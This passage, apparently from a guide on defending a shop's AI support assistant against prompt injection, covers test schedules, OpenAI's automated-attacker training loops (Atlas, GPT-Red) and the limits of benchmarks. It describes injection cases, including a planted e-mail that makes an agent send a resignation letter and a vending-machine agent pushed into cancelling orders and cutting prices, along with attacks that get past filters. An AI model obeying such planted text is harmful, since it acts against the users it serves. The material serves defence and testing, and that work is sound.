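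Edits to the system prompt matter too. OpenAI tested its models in simulated office work designed to elicit mistakes such as unauthorised payments and data leaks. Adding written instructions on when to ask the user first cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of bad outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. These tests measured mistakes in general, not injections, but they show how much the effect of a system prompt can depend on the model, so the warnings the shop wrote for its old model may do little for the next one.

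A workable schedule for the shop would be:

| Occasion | Tests |
|---|---|
| Any change to the code | All rule tests |
| A change to the system prompt, tool descriptions, search or sampling settings | 60 runs of each attack and 20 of each control |
| A new model or model version | 300 runs of each attack and 100 of each control |
| A new tool, input or exit | Update the table, write new tests, then run everything |

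With 12 attack cases, each change of model requires 3,600 attack runs, which cost about $300 at eight cents each. Few companies change models often enough for this to be a serious expense.

### OpenAI's response loop for Atlas

A company that trains its own model can also feed its test results back into the model. OpenAI described such a loop for the Atlas browser agent, which read web pages and clicked and typed for the user, in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published on 22 December. It works as follows:

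1. An automated attacker, a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, proposes an injection.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent on it and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker revises its proposal and tries again, several times over.
3. When the attacker finds a new class of injection that works, OpenAI trains an updated agent model against it, with priority for the attacks that current agents fail to resist.
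4. Engineers study the records of the attack and change what surrounds the model, such as monitoring, the safety instructions in its input and other safeguards.
5. If OpenAI observes outsiders using an attack, it imitates the attack inside the loop.

By December this had produced a retrained model, which OpenAI had released to all Atlas users along with stronger safeguards. In OpenAI's demonstration, a planted e-mail made the agent send a resignation letter when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. The company has an advantage over outside attackers because it can see its agent's private reasoning and use far more computing power. It still considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

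OpenAI published no success rates with this account, so readers couldn't judge how much the update had helped. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in June 2026, half a year later, the security company LayerX bypassed safeguards in several AI browsers, including Atlas, and made them leak credentials. The loop had not removed every vulnerability, although one successful attack can't show whether such attacks had become rarer.

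OpenAI published numbers in July, in *GPT‑Red* (2026). It trained GPT-Red, a stronger automated attacker, and a group of defending models against each other at the same time. The attacker was rewarded for successful injections, and the defenders for resisting them and finishing the user's task. Each training environment had its own threat model, which specified what the attacker controlled (such as part of a file or the body of an e-mail) and what counted as success.

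In a copy of an earlier public contest, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. It also attacked a real vending machine that an AI agent managed in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals, which included cancelling another customer's order and reducing the price of an expensive item to $0.50, the lowest the machine allowed. That minimum price was deterministic but far too low to be useful. A minimum tied to each item's cost would have been better, just as the shop's refund limit depends on what the customer paid.

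OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. One class of direct injection that had succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 succeeded less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, though a rate near 10% would be high for attacks the company already knew about. OpenAI also checked that the model hadn't become safer just by refusing more, and found its normal abilities unaffected. It does not make GPT-Red available to the public.

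The results for GPT-6 Astra followed in September:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect attacks resisted, OpenAI's automated attacker | 96.23% | 99.79% |
| At least one success in 15 attempts, Gray Swan's attacks | 27.0% | 8.5% |

The upper row is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI trains its models against the same kind of attacker it uses to test them. Gray Swan is an outside company, and its 1,810 attacks come from public contests earlier in 2026, so the improvement on those attacks is good evidence that the training generalizes. The remaining risk also looks higher on these attacks, since an attacker with 15 tries would still succeed in about one scenario out of twelve.

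A team can't calculate one row from the other. If Astra's 0.21% failure rate applied independently to each try, at least one of 15 tries would succeed 3% of the time, well below 8.5%. The same calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol gives 44%, well above 27.0%. The attacks differ, and so does how failures cluster, so the shop should look for results that match both its own channel and its number of tries.

The shop rents its model and can't retrain it, but after each incident it can change the safeguards around the model, add the case to its tests and report the attack to the provider, which may train against it. It can also follow OpenAI's advice to Atlas users to avoid broad requests that let an agent take whatever action seems necessary. For example, "Answer the question about delivery" gives an injection less room to redirect the agent than "Deal with this ticket" does.

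### What AgentDojo and other benchmarks can still show

Public benchmarks provide ready-made tests, and AgentDojo has been among the most popular since 2024. But a good score on an old benchmark now means little for a strong model.

In OpenAI's August system card, GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 1.000 on an older test of known injections that arrive through connected apps, as GPT-5.5 Instant had at its launch. Yet Gray Swan's attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 27.0% of scenarios within 15 attempts. The two tests may have used different versions of the model, but that probably doesn't account for the whole gap. In September, OpenAI retired the connected-apps test and another for search and function calls because recent models had saturated them.

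AgentDojo's original attacks are limited because, as Yang and colleagues point out, they are openly worded commands, unrelated to the task, that demand a sensitive action immediately. In their test with 48 reworded attacks, the number that succeeded against one defence, TSGuard, rose from 4 to 26, which made it hardly better than no defence.

*Beyond Instruction Override* found a similar gap with attacks that alter the outcome of a task without replacing it. Its 1,343 main attacks each rely on one kind of influence, such as a false rule or a false claim about the current state of an order. A defence that detects and removes injections cut the success rate of attacks with plainly stated goals to 2.4%, but false claims about the current state still worked 12.1% of the time. A defence that restricts which tools an agent may use made little difference, as 15.4% of attacks succeeded with it and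 17.0% without it. The agent needed those tools for its real task, and the attacks changed only the values.

AgentDojo is still useful despite these results. A model or defence that fails against crude, well-known attacks will certainly fail against better ones. The benchmark is also good for measuring how much a defence limits an agent's ordinary work. Tests of FIDES, Microsoft's system of data labels, showed how many banking and office tasks an agent could no longer complete under strict policies, and that number doesn't depend on how clever the attacks are. If a design is supposed to block an effect completely, even one successful attack on an old test reveals a mistake in the design or the labels.

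In 2026, a low attack success rate on AgentDojo is very weak evidence that a probabilistic defence works. The benchmark's texts have been public for two years, and developers may have trained models and detectors on them, deliberately or not. The shop would learn more from testing 30 cases in its own ticket format than from running the benchmark again.

### Repairs that fit only the recorded cases

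The shop's own tests can become less useful in the same way. Suppose an engineer adds the stranger's sentence to a block list. The original case will then pass 300 runs out of 300, and the team will report a failure rate below 1%, even though the next stranger will use a different sentence. Less obvious versions of this mistake are common, such as adjusting the system prompt until every saved attack fails.

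The usual protection is to hold some cases back. OpenAI generated half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests with an attacker model that it never used for training. It also retests each new model on jailbreaks from earlier periods and then looks for new ones. The shop can do something similar on a small scale by randomly splitting its published variants into two groups. Engineers may read and use one group while they adjust filters and prompts, but they run the other only to measure the result.

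If the assistant resists 99% of the attacks in the working group but only 80% of those in the reserved group, the fix is overfitted to the working group. Once an engineer has studied a failure from the reserved group and changed the prompt because of it, that case belongs in the working group, and the team needs to replace it with a new one from a later public collection or an outside tester. The attacks in one collection may all share a style, which limits what a random split of it can test. It therefore helps to reserve a whole collection that the engineers haven't used.

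The restricted lookup is unlikely to fail such a test, so the reserved cases matter most where the shop has no such rule. No fixed check will catch every false statement in a draft. An employee who reads a false statement that the sender has already returned a parcel may approve a refund that is within the limit but still wrong.
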